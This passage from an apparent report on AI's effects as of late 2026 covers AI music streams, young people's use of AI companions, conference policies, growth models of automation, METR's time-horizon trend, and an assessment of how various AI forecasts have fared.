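Even that figure overstates how often people choose to hear AI-generated tracks. In 2025, up to 85% of these tracks' streams were fraudulent, typically because someone was using bots to play a track and collect the royalties. If the proportion is still that high, genuine plays of AI-generated tracks make up about 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

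Comparing AI's share of uploads (more than half) with its share of streams (1–3%) is somewhat misleading, though. Listeners choose from everything ever uploaded, including decades of familiar songs, so a single day's uploads would get few streams whoever made them. Deezer also labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so they are harder to find. The figures show how much people listen to AI music when a service does not promote it. A service that put cheap AI tracks into its background playlists might see a very different share. The count of fully AI-generated tracks also leaves out musicians who use AI for part of a song, and that partial use may turn out to be the more important change.

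AI now generates half of the new music on one streaming service, but not many people listen to it. Few people in 2022 would have expected AI to produce that much within four years, and someone who did would probably also have expected it to have many listeners.

### AI companions

Young people took up AI for conversation much faster than listeners took up AI music. A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026).

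The survey gives little evidence that AI has replaced human friends. About 93% of the young people surveyed had at least one strong friendship in person, and 33% had used AI as a companion. Even if all of the 7% without such a friendship had used an AI companion, they would make up only about a fifth of its users. At least roughly four in five users therefore also had a close friend.

Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Lonely people may turn to AI, or AI may take up time they would have spent with others, and a survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations. A trial that gave only some volunteers access to an AI companion could, at least over a few months. "Have used" also covers people who tried a companion app once and people who talk to one every night. How often people use these apps matters more than the headline figure for judging whether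 friendship is changing.

### Research institutions

Theoretical computer scientists have changed some of their rules because of AI. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, received about 800 papers for each of its two previous editions, while its public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026.

In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the conference's programme committee writes that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Its experimental rules limit each person to five submissions, which are public and carry their authors' names. Each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

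The video requirement exists because a correct proof no longer shows that the person submitting it understands it. A researcher who proved a difficult theorem used to almost have to understand it, so a committee that checked the proof was also checking the researcher's understanding. Now a person can submit a correct proof that an AI wrote. The committee has started to test understanding separately rather than try to ban such proofs. Hiring committees face the same problem. In *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes how a group of theory faculty urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

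This is one of the clearest cases so far of an institution reorganising itself around AI, and it took months rather than decades. The change was easy because a small committee sets the rules, can revise them every year, and did not have to replace any buildings or machines. The committee also had little choice once the number of papers doubled. A hospital or a court would need new staff, new budgets and often new laws to change as much. The rules are an experiment for a single conference, so the committee may drop them after 2027.

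Economists who have run government research offices disagree about how AI will affect those offices. EconoTimes reports that Jason Furman, who chaired the US Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to 2017 with a staff of roughly 35, thinks a team of about ten with AI could now handle much of its analytical work. Casey Mulligan, a former chief economist of the same council, found that AI tools he built in two federal offices helped increase demand for economists. Both may be right, since Furman is estimating what AI could do and Mulligan is describing what happened in two offices. Claudia Sahm, formerly of the Federal Reserve, asked where future senior economists would come from if the junior posts disappeared.

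### What four years can show about decades

These records can test forecasts about the next few years. Predictions made in 2023 that AI would cause mass unemployment by 2026 were wrong, as were predictions that employers would ignore it. The data also show that the first place to look for effects is in the hiring of beginners, rather than in dismissals or among experienced staff.

They are much less useful for telling whether change will be slow or fast, because the two can look almost identical at the start. Suppose AI raises national output by 0.1% in its first year and the effect doubles every year. It reaches 0.8% in the fourth year and 51% in the tenth. If the effect instead grows by a steady 0.2 percentage points a year, it also reaches 0.8% in the fourth year, but only 2% in the tenth. In the first three years the two paths differ by at most 0.2 percentage points of output, which is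 too little to detect because statisticians revise output figures by more than that.

A technology's long-run effects can be larger or smaller than early trends suggest. Electricity had hardly affected factories four years after it first went on sale, and the trends behind the 1964 warning to President Johnson about automation soon ended.

The records also lag behind the technology. The ADP study's data end in June 2026, before most of the year's mathematical proofs, and firms often use models that are a year or more old. The modest effects on employment therefore partly reflect weaker systems than those that now exist. Current AI could affect the labour market more than these records show, though the effects may not grow in proportion to improvements in the models.

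In October 2025 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) listed what was still unknown, including how employment trends would develop and which jobs would grow. It also knew very little about what was happening in other countries, a gap that Chandar and Klein Teeselink have since begun to fill. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their latest revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen write that they do not know whether the patterns will "accelerate, stabilize, or reverse".

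Some of the most important effects cannot appear yet. A person who was 22 in 2023 and could not get a first job in software may have found one at 25, with little lasting harm, or may have left the field for good. If many left, employers will start to run short of experienced developers in the 2030s, unless AI can do senior work by then. The teenagers in the Gallup survey will be middle-aged before anyone can say whether growing up with AI companions changed how they form friendships.

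## What growth models say about partial and full automation

Four years of data cannot show whether AI's economic effects will level off or keep growing. To look further ahead, economists use growth models, which forecast output from an assumption about which tasks AI will take over. The forecasts range from less than 1% of extra productivity over a decade to growth of more than 30% a year, mostly because their assumptions about tasks differ.

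### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low forecast comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who first released it in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a result called Hulten's theorem, which for small changes gives

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

Each task counts in proportion to its cost. If tasks that make up 10% of an economy's costs become 20% cheaper, the same output costs 2% less, so the same resources can produce about 2% more. Acemoglu's calculation has four steps:

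1. About 20% of work, measured by wages, consists of tasks that AI could affect.
2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that work within ten years, which comes to 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI cuts the labour cost of these tasks by 27%, the average from two early experiments on writing and customer support. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the total falls by 14.4%.
4. The gain in total factor productivity is 4.6% × 14.4%, or 0.66%.

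Acemoglu's "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the experiments behind it used fairly easy tasks, and he lowered it to 0.53% to allow for harder ones.

The arithmetic is right, but advances in AI have made at least two of the inputs out of date. The 20% comes from judgements that people and GPT-4 made in 2023, before models could operate software for hours unattended. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, in which a firm often had to pay for a system built for a single task. One general model can now do many tasks for the price of a subscription. The 27% cost saving is harder to judge because METR's two trials with programmers gave opposite results. It may still be reasonable for people who use AI as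 an assistant, but it would be far too low for tasks that AI does alone.

The result is very sensitive to these inputs. If AI could affect 40% of work, firms used it for half of that, and the saving were 30%, the gain would be 6%, nine times Acemoglu's figure. According to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices in 2024 and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year. That is about 7% over a decade.

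Data on actual AI use provide a rough check on Acemoglu's ten-year total of 0.66%. If labour is 60% of costs, Narayanan's estimate of how much AI had raised labour productivity by August 2024 implies a gain of about 0.08–0.5% in total factor productivity. The top of that range is most of Acemoglu's total in less than two years. The estimate depends on people's own reports of how much they use AI, so it cannot refute his figure, but it makes the figure look low.

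*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay, objects that Acemoglu leaves out the most important ways AI could raise productivity, above all through research. This omission is serious because a cost saving happens once, while faster research adds to growth every year. If AI raised annual productivity growth by just 0.2 percentage points through better research, the cumulative gain would pass Acemoglu's 0.66% in the fourth year. His figure is best read as an estimate of what the AI of 2023 would have done if it had stopped improving.

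### Bottlenecks

Hulten's theorem works only for small changes. When AI makes a large share of the work almost free, the work that remains limits output. Suppose an analyst needs ten hours to produce a report, and AI can do five of them instantly. The analyst can now finish two reports in ten hours, but no more than two, however fast the AI becomes. If a share s of the necessary work becomes instant and the rest does not speed up, output rises by a factor of at most

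1 / (1 − s).

Automating half the work multiplies output by 2, automating 90% multiplies it by 10, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. Going from 90% to 99% therefore multiplies output by 10, just as automating the first 90% does.

Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the remaining tasks weak links. The idea goes back to a 1993 model named after the rubber O-ring whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. The computer inverts a matrix instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

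The simple bound assumes a fixed recipe, in which every report needs the same five hours of human work. Real producers have some room to substitute. A firm with unlimited free analysis might get by with fewer meetings, for example. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0 the recipe is fixed, and at σ = 1 no task is essential, so an infinite amount of one would make output infinite. Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3. If AI makes tasks with a share s of total costs free, and nobody changes jobs, their formula for the rise in output is

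(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so with σ = 0.5 unlimited free software would raise output by only 2%. Jones and Tonetti also consider free cognitive work, which they take to be half of all labour and a third of the economy. With σ = 0.3, this would raise output by about 19%.

That figure seems small, partly because the calculation assumes that the people who used to do the cognitive work add nothing elsewhere. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) assume instead that workers and other inputs move to the remaining tasks. This changes the exponent in the formula to 1 / (1 − σ) and raises the gain from free cognitive work from 19% to 78%. The table shows how many times larger output becomes under each assumption.

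| Share of work that becomes free | Fixed recipe, people move | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, people move | σ = 0.5, people move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.7 | 27 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 7.2 | 720 | 10,000 |

An accountant cannot rewire houses without retraining, so the "nobody moves" column probably describes the first few years better, and the other columns the long run. There is also reason to be sceptical of the largest numbers, which, as Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge, assume unlimited AI work on every automated task. If AI could supply only nine times as much work as people had put in before, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. They estimate that the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million human-level workers, fewer than the American labour force.

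Nobody knows the right value of σ either. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates from 0.45 to 0.87, and Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4–0.5. These estimates measure how readily firms substituted between machines and workers in the past, when neither was close to free.

### Simulations with weak links

Jones and Tonetti tested their model on American history before using it to look ahead. They estimate that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, total factor productivity in the private sector would have grown 87% less. Automation helped mainly by moving tasks from people to machines, which improved at least three percentage points a year faster. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) summarises a talk in which they attributed around half of all past economic growth to automation.

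The researchers had no official record of which tasks machines had taken over, so they asked ChatGPT, a step they call their "heroic measurement". Their simulations use the resulting estimate of the machines' advantage, 3.6 percentage points a year, which falls to 0.1 when they halve the pace of automation that ChatGPT reported.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, automation produces more ideas, which make further automation possible. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be at constant growth. In an earlier draft, they put the gain in output by 2060 at 19%, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

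Their second simulation assumes that machines throughout the economy start to improve as fast as computers have. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is a sign that the model no longer applies, but growth clearly accelerates under this assumption. In slides from May 2026, Jones raised the peak rate labelled in this scenario to 13%. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to Jones, predicts at least 30% by 2040, because its author thinks automation will come sooner. So far the economy has not followed the second simulation, in which growth starts at 4.2% in 2020 and passes 6% by 2030. American output per hour grew by 2.1% in the latest year.

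Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) treats the weak-link argument as a reason to expect slow change. Only the first of the two simulations supports that conclusion. Jones himself believes AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

Whether machines can ever do the last few tasks also determines labour's share of income. If a few essential tasks always need people, their work becomes so scarce compared with everything else that labour's share eventually approaches 100%. If machines can do every task, the share approaches zero, and nearly all income goes to the machines' owners. In the simulations, a difference of 3% in the tasks that machines can ever do separates these opposite outcomes.

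Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that little in the model is specific to AI. In the model, a single common stock of ideas improves every task, whereas firms would presumably aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. The model also has no way for AI to improve AI specifically, and no digital workers whom a company could add by buying more computers. Adding any of these features would speed up growth, but Coey admits that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building them.

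### Growth that feeds on itself

If AI can do nearly everything, 1 − s approaches zero and the bound disappears. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output rising more than 30% above its previous peak in a year, about ten times the usual rate in rich countries. Their main argument is that labour is the only major input that investment cannot increase. A company can use higher profits to buy more machines but not to create more engineers. If AI could do the engineers' work, higher output would pay for more AI workers, which would produce still more output.

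Research makes the feedback stronger. Suppose that doubling all the machines and AI workers multiplies output by 2^β. If β is 1, twice the inputs make twice the output, as when a company builds a second identical factory. The same investment also pays for research, which makes every input more productive, though new ideas become harder to find. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth accelerates if

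β + r > 1,

where r is the return to research after allowing for that difficulty. An estimate for the American economy puts r at about 0.32, so growth accelerates whenever β is above 0.68.

Suppose growth accelerates, so that output takes 20 years to double and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. The second doubling takes 16 years and the third takes 12.8. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 100 years, which is why these models produce infinite output on a particular date. In reality something must stop the process before then, so it is more useful to ask how much output grows first.

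Explosive growth does not strictly need research. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if an AI worker as productive as the average American needs $15,000 of hardware and electricity, an economy that invests about 20% of its output, as rich countries already do, would pass 30% growth without new technology. But the $15,000 depends on a guess at how much computation a human brain does. If the brain does ten times as much, the economy would have to invest everything it produced to grow that fast. Hardware has become cheaper since 2023, which strengthens their case, but they left out the cost of robots, which weakens it.

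Epoch AI's model, described in *GATE* (2025), also includes how spending leads to automation. Investment in chips and in hardware and software research determines how much effective computing power AI developers have. Between a starting point and full automation, every tenfold increase in effective computing power automates the same additional share of tasks. If full automation takes five tenfold increases, each one automates another 20% of tasks. Automation raises output, part of which pays for more chips.

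Users can change these settings, so GATE is more a tool for comparing assumptions than a forecast. It leaves out shortages of training data, which could make its projections too fast, and AI's effect on research outside computing, which could make them too slow. It also assumes that AI will eventually automate every task, and people who expect slow growth doubt this.

### Regulation, physical limits and demand for human work

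Governments could restrict how developers train AI or where firms may use it. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the rewards for allowing AI would be enormous and because, as training gets cheaper, governments would have to monitor more and more people. They cite England's bans on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers during the industrial revolution, which failed because of smuggling. But England was trying to keep a technology from other countries, which is much harder than requiring people to make certain decisions in a country's own courts and hospitals. If such rules covered 10% of necessary work in most large economies, they would restore the bottleneck.

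By one estimate, the Earth receives about a thousand times the energy people now use, and people have built on only about 1.5% of its habitable land. This leaves room for output to grow about a hundredfold even without better efficiency. At 30% a year, the economy would grow that much in less than 18 years. Physical limits therefore allow explosive growth, but probably only for a short time unless efficiency also improves.

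The speed of building may be a tighter limit. China's economy grew about 10% a year for long periods and 15% at its fastest, and Erdil and Besiroglu think it is feasible to double the faster rate with AI's help. But China was copying factories and power stations that already existed elsewhere, so an economy at the frontier would have the added work of designing them.

People may also prefer that humans do some work. Chess programs have been better than any human for decades, but audiences still pay to watch human champions. The same preference could apply to teachers or therapists. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that 5–10% of today's tasks are like this and use σ = 0.7, which still lets output grow more than a thousandfold. This result depends heavily on σ. With 10% of tasks reserved for people and σ = 0.3, output grows 27-fold. Over ten years, that would still be explosive growth of 39% a year,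 but over forty years it would be less than 9% a year.

After reviewing these and other objections, Erdil and Besiroglu judge explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI automates nearly everything. They warn against high confidence either way, because no economist has been able to test these models under conditions close to the ones the models describe.

### How far a demonstration bears on the disagreement

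With full automation, growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model. Jones writes in his slides, "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" Erdil and Besiroglu accept that tasks which resist automation can hold growth back. The two pairs disagree about σ and about how quickly change would happen, but the largest difference between their forecasts comes from whether they expect AI to do most tasks or practically all of them.

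A striking AI result is poor evidence of whether automation will eventually be full or partial, because we would expect it in either case. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, the paths with full and with incomplete automation are indistinguishable for 75 years. In an optional setting of *GATE*, investors consider several possible paths of automation. These paths coincide until some of them level off, and investors can reject a path only once AI has gone beyond it.

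Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to stop at 50% of tasks, stop at 90%, or automate all of them. Once AI passes 50%, the forecaster can rule out the first possibility, and the chance of full automation rises from a third to a half. It stays there until AI reaches 90%, however many impressive results appear in between. If production requires every task in fixed proportions, stopping at 90% limits output to ten times today's level, while full automation has no such limit.

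The most informative demonstrations are therefore on tasks that would be among the last to be automated. Jones and Tonetti suggest candidates including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is almost no evidence about whether AI can do any of these. It is better evidence about research, the channel that Acemoglu left out. But most sciences also need experiments, and proving a theorem does not show that AI can run them.

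A forecaster would learn more about the prospect of full automation from a video of a robot rewiring one old house than from another theorem. The robot would still have to do the job in thousands of unfamiliar houses without an electrician on hand, because otherwise the need for electricians would limit how much work could be done. Nor can any demonstration settle whether parents would leave their children in a kindergarten with no adults.

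## Forecasts built on AI progress and how they have fared

Ronen Eldan concluded from GPT-4 that the world was bound to change, but he was relying on an impression and could not say when. Other forecasts extrapolate from the scores of successive AI systems on the same test. Forecasters use the rate of improvement to predict dates, and can find out within months if they are wrong. But the trend covers only what the test measures, so predicting how society will change requires further assumptions.

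### The length of task that AI can finish

The most widely used trend comes from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

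chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the horizon for 80% success. If b is 1, for example, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% one.

The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, and an agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person. It also averages very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

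From 2019 to early 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, reaching roughly 110 minutes. Growth has been faster since 2024. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) gives estimates of 4 and 4.5 months for the current doubling time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post by a METR researcher, puts the horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which followed two and a half months later.

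That 12-hour figure, from February 2026, is among the last that METR could measure reliably with the tasks it had then. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. In November it released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that such progress is also getting harder to measure.

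The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including their failed attempts, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in those human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

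To see how much this matters, take 12 hours in February 2026 as the starting point. If the horizon doubles every d months, then after m months it is

12 hours × 2^(m / d).

The horizon would have to double 7.4 times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. It would get there in the summer of 2028 if it doubles every four months, and in mid-2030 if it doubles every seven. An error of a factor of 2.3 in the starting value shifts the date by only five to eight months, so most of the uncertainty comes from the doubling time.

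A steady doubling of AI time horizons may also be harder to sustain than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

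### What a social forecast has to add

Even if the time horizon reaches a working year in 2028, a forecaster who wants to know what this means for accountants still has to decide whether AI improves at accounting as it does at software, and whether a success rate of 50% or 80% is useful to a client. The forecaster also needs to know how much it costs to check the work, how quickly firms reorganise, and how much more accounting people would buy if it became cheaper. METR's data are relevant only to the first two questions.

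METR warns that even an eight-hour time horizon does not mean an AI can automate jobs. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and can be scored by computer. The people it times know nothing about the project beforehand, so a task that takes them eight hours might take an experienced employee much less time. AI performance was substantially lower when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

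OpenAI and Google have published data on how well AI handles their own employees' requests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at 80% success, time horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for the same model and 41 times Google's. His estimate for the best models of September is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the OpenAI figure and 177 times the Google one. Those ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

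A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the trend by about five doublings, or 20 months at the recent pace. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks imply. If that continues, the delay will keep growing. But four months is a short period, and internal requests are an imperfect measure. If a quarter of employees' requests at every length are impossible or too vague for anyone to do, no model can reach 80% success at any length. Naam's benchmark estimates are also extrapolations, since METR has not reliably measured horizons that long.

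METR's November update gives similar evidence about work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at evaluation design, where METR rates the newer ones "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" a year earlier.

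### Three forecasts, claim by claim

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", an essay that extrapolated trends in computing power and algorithms to AGI by 2027. AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project released in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate AI research and become superintelligent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. In May he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

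These are their main claims about what AI would be able to do:

| Source | Capability claim | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Models outpace college graduates across knowledge work | 2025–26 | Right for many well-defined tasks, wrong for whole jobs |
| Aschenbrenner | Open models fade | No date | Wrong: the best are months behind |
| Aschenbrenner | AI can do an AI researcher's job | 2027 | Not yet due |
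| AI 2027 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | Mid-2025 | Too fast: the best score was 74.5% |
| AI 2027 | AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Amodei | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Wrong for software as a whole |
| Amodei | AI writes essentially all code | March 2026 | Wrong for software as a whole |

Whether Aschenbrenner's claim about graduates holds depends on the test. GPT-5.4 won or tied on about 83% of the professional tasks in OpenAI's GDPval, but no model that Hong tried in November met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. He was most clearly wrong about open models, which anyone can download. By mid-2026, Chinese open models were about three to six months behind the best closed systems. This error matters because he also argues that the United States could keep a lasting lead by guarding its laboratories' secrets.

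In October 2025 Amodei said the 90% figure already held inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. His original statement was not limited to particular companies. It was also partly a claim about adoption, since it required programmers everywhere to hand over their work to AI within six months.

The social and economic claims have a different pattern:

| Source | Social or economic claim | Due | Position in December 2026 |
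|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Investment accelerates towards a trillion dollars | Late 2020s | Ahead of his projections so far |
| Aschenbrenner | AI revenue of about $100 billion a year | Mid-2026 | Right for OpenAI and Anthropic together, too high for either alone |
| Aschenbrenner | The US government starts a formal AGI project | 2027–28 | Not yet due |
| AI 2027 | Personal-assistant agents struggle to find users | Mid-2025 | Right |
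| AI 2027 | The leading company earns $18 billion a year | Late 2025 | Slightly too low: OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| AI 2027 | Turmoil in the job market for junior programmers | Late 2026 | Partly right: hiring has fallen |
| Amodei | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs go, with unemployment at 10–20% | 2026–30 | Not yet due, and unemployment is nowhere near that level |

Most of the forecasts that have come true are about money going into AI companies. That is an economic change, but it is little evidence of how the rest of society will work. Most forecasts of civilisational change are for dates that have not yet arrived.

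The deadline for Amodei's jobs forecast is May 2030. In the ADP payroll data, young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI had fallen 19% behind other jobs by June 2026, and the gap had grown by about four points in 11 months. At that rate it would reach 50% in 2033, so it would have to grow much faster for the forecast to come true. Amodei said only that AI "could" have this effect, so he can still call the forecast a warning if it fails.

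### How the authors of AI 2027 graded themselves

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project reviewed its predictions for 2025, comparing the speed of real progress on each measurable one with the speed in its AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that progress overall ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event the scenario placed 24 months after publication would happen after about 37 months.

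The authors averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally raises the average to 75%. The time horizon had grown at 66% of the pace predicted in the graph they first published, but that graph contained an error. Against the corrected graph, the figure was 104%.

They judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on track, though some were easy to get right. They acknowledge that one, about how companies train models to follow a written specification, was already true when they published. The scenario also put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was two months at most.

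Outside assessments of AI 2027 have been fairly favourable. Staff at FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, had predicted slower progress and found the scenario far-fetched in 2025, but a year later the firm wrote that many of the scenario's specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that progress has since run at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Revenue is further ahead of the scenario than before. AI 2027 projected that the largest company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

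The authors' expected dates got later during 2025 and earlier again in April 2026. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The term means, roughly, that an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. By 10 November all the authors thought one would probably arrive in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). They also gave a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI would be better than the top human experts at virtually everything and able to automate all white-collar work.

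The biggest reason for that change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI accelerated progress 1.7-fold, which is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

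In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such an acceleration by November. Either the model was badly wrong or the new estimate is too high, and readers cannot easily tell which, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. It is therefore a weak basis for moving a forecast by a year or more, but ignoring it would be a mistake, because METR's staff saw the data and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

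The new forecast covers only what AI could do, so even if it is exactly right, the number of office workers in January 2028 might be about the same as now.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Errors in the other direction have been at least as common. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. One surprise cannot prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. But the experts had given this result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters had, and there were other surprises of this kind.

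In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey about future milestones. Their median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. Todd, who had been much bolder than the researchers, had still given only a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

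Todd's review compares forecasts by several groups over 18 months, including his own. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions with known answers, by the end of 2026. That was more than most forecasters expected. The best systems reached 40% a year early and 94% by September. He also forecast a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but the top score was already 53% by the end of 2025. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that what those leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

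Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether this would last, so he split the difference between the old rate and the new one. He also read low scores too literally. When scores double at a steady rate, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so models that score very low on a test may soon do well on it.

People who measure AI progress made similar mistakes. The METR researcher who wrote about underestimating AI had forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. By February, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. According to the same post, it had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably. The researcher no longer thought it plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end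 of the year.

Terence Tao's forecast was one of the most accurate. In 2023 he expected that AI would be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research by 2026, if used properly and combined with tools such as proof checkers and internet search. The Decoder judges that this came true. The forecast was more useful than a date for AGI because Tao specified a role and the conditions under which AI could fill it. He also expected the same "in many other fields", but there is much less evidence for that part.

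Cautious forecasts have done better on the economy so far. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. They somewhat underestimated adoption. Most expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. The errors were largest for test scores, smaller for revenue and adoption, and small or absent for GDP.

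That ordering may not last. Large economic effects were always expected later, so a forecast of little change by 2026 was easy to get right.

### What panels expect for growth and work

The most detailed survey on the economy is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities. It covers academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. In all five groups the median forecast for American economic growth was 2.5% a year. Typical official and private forecasts are 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

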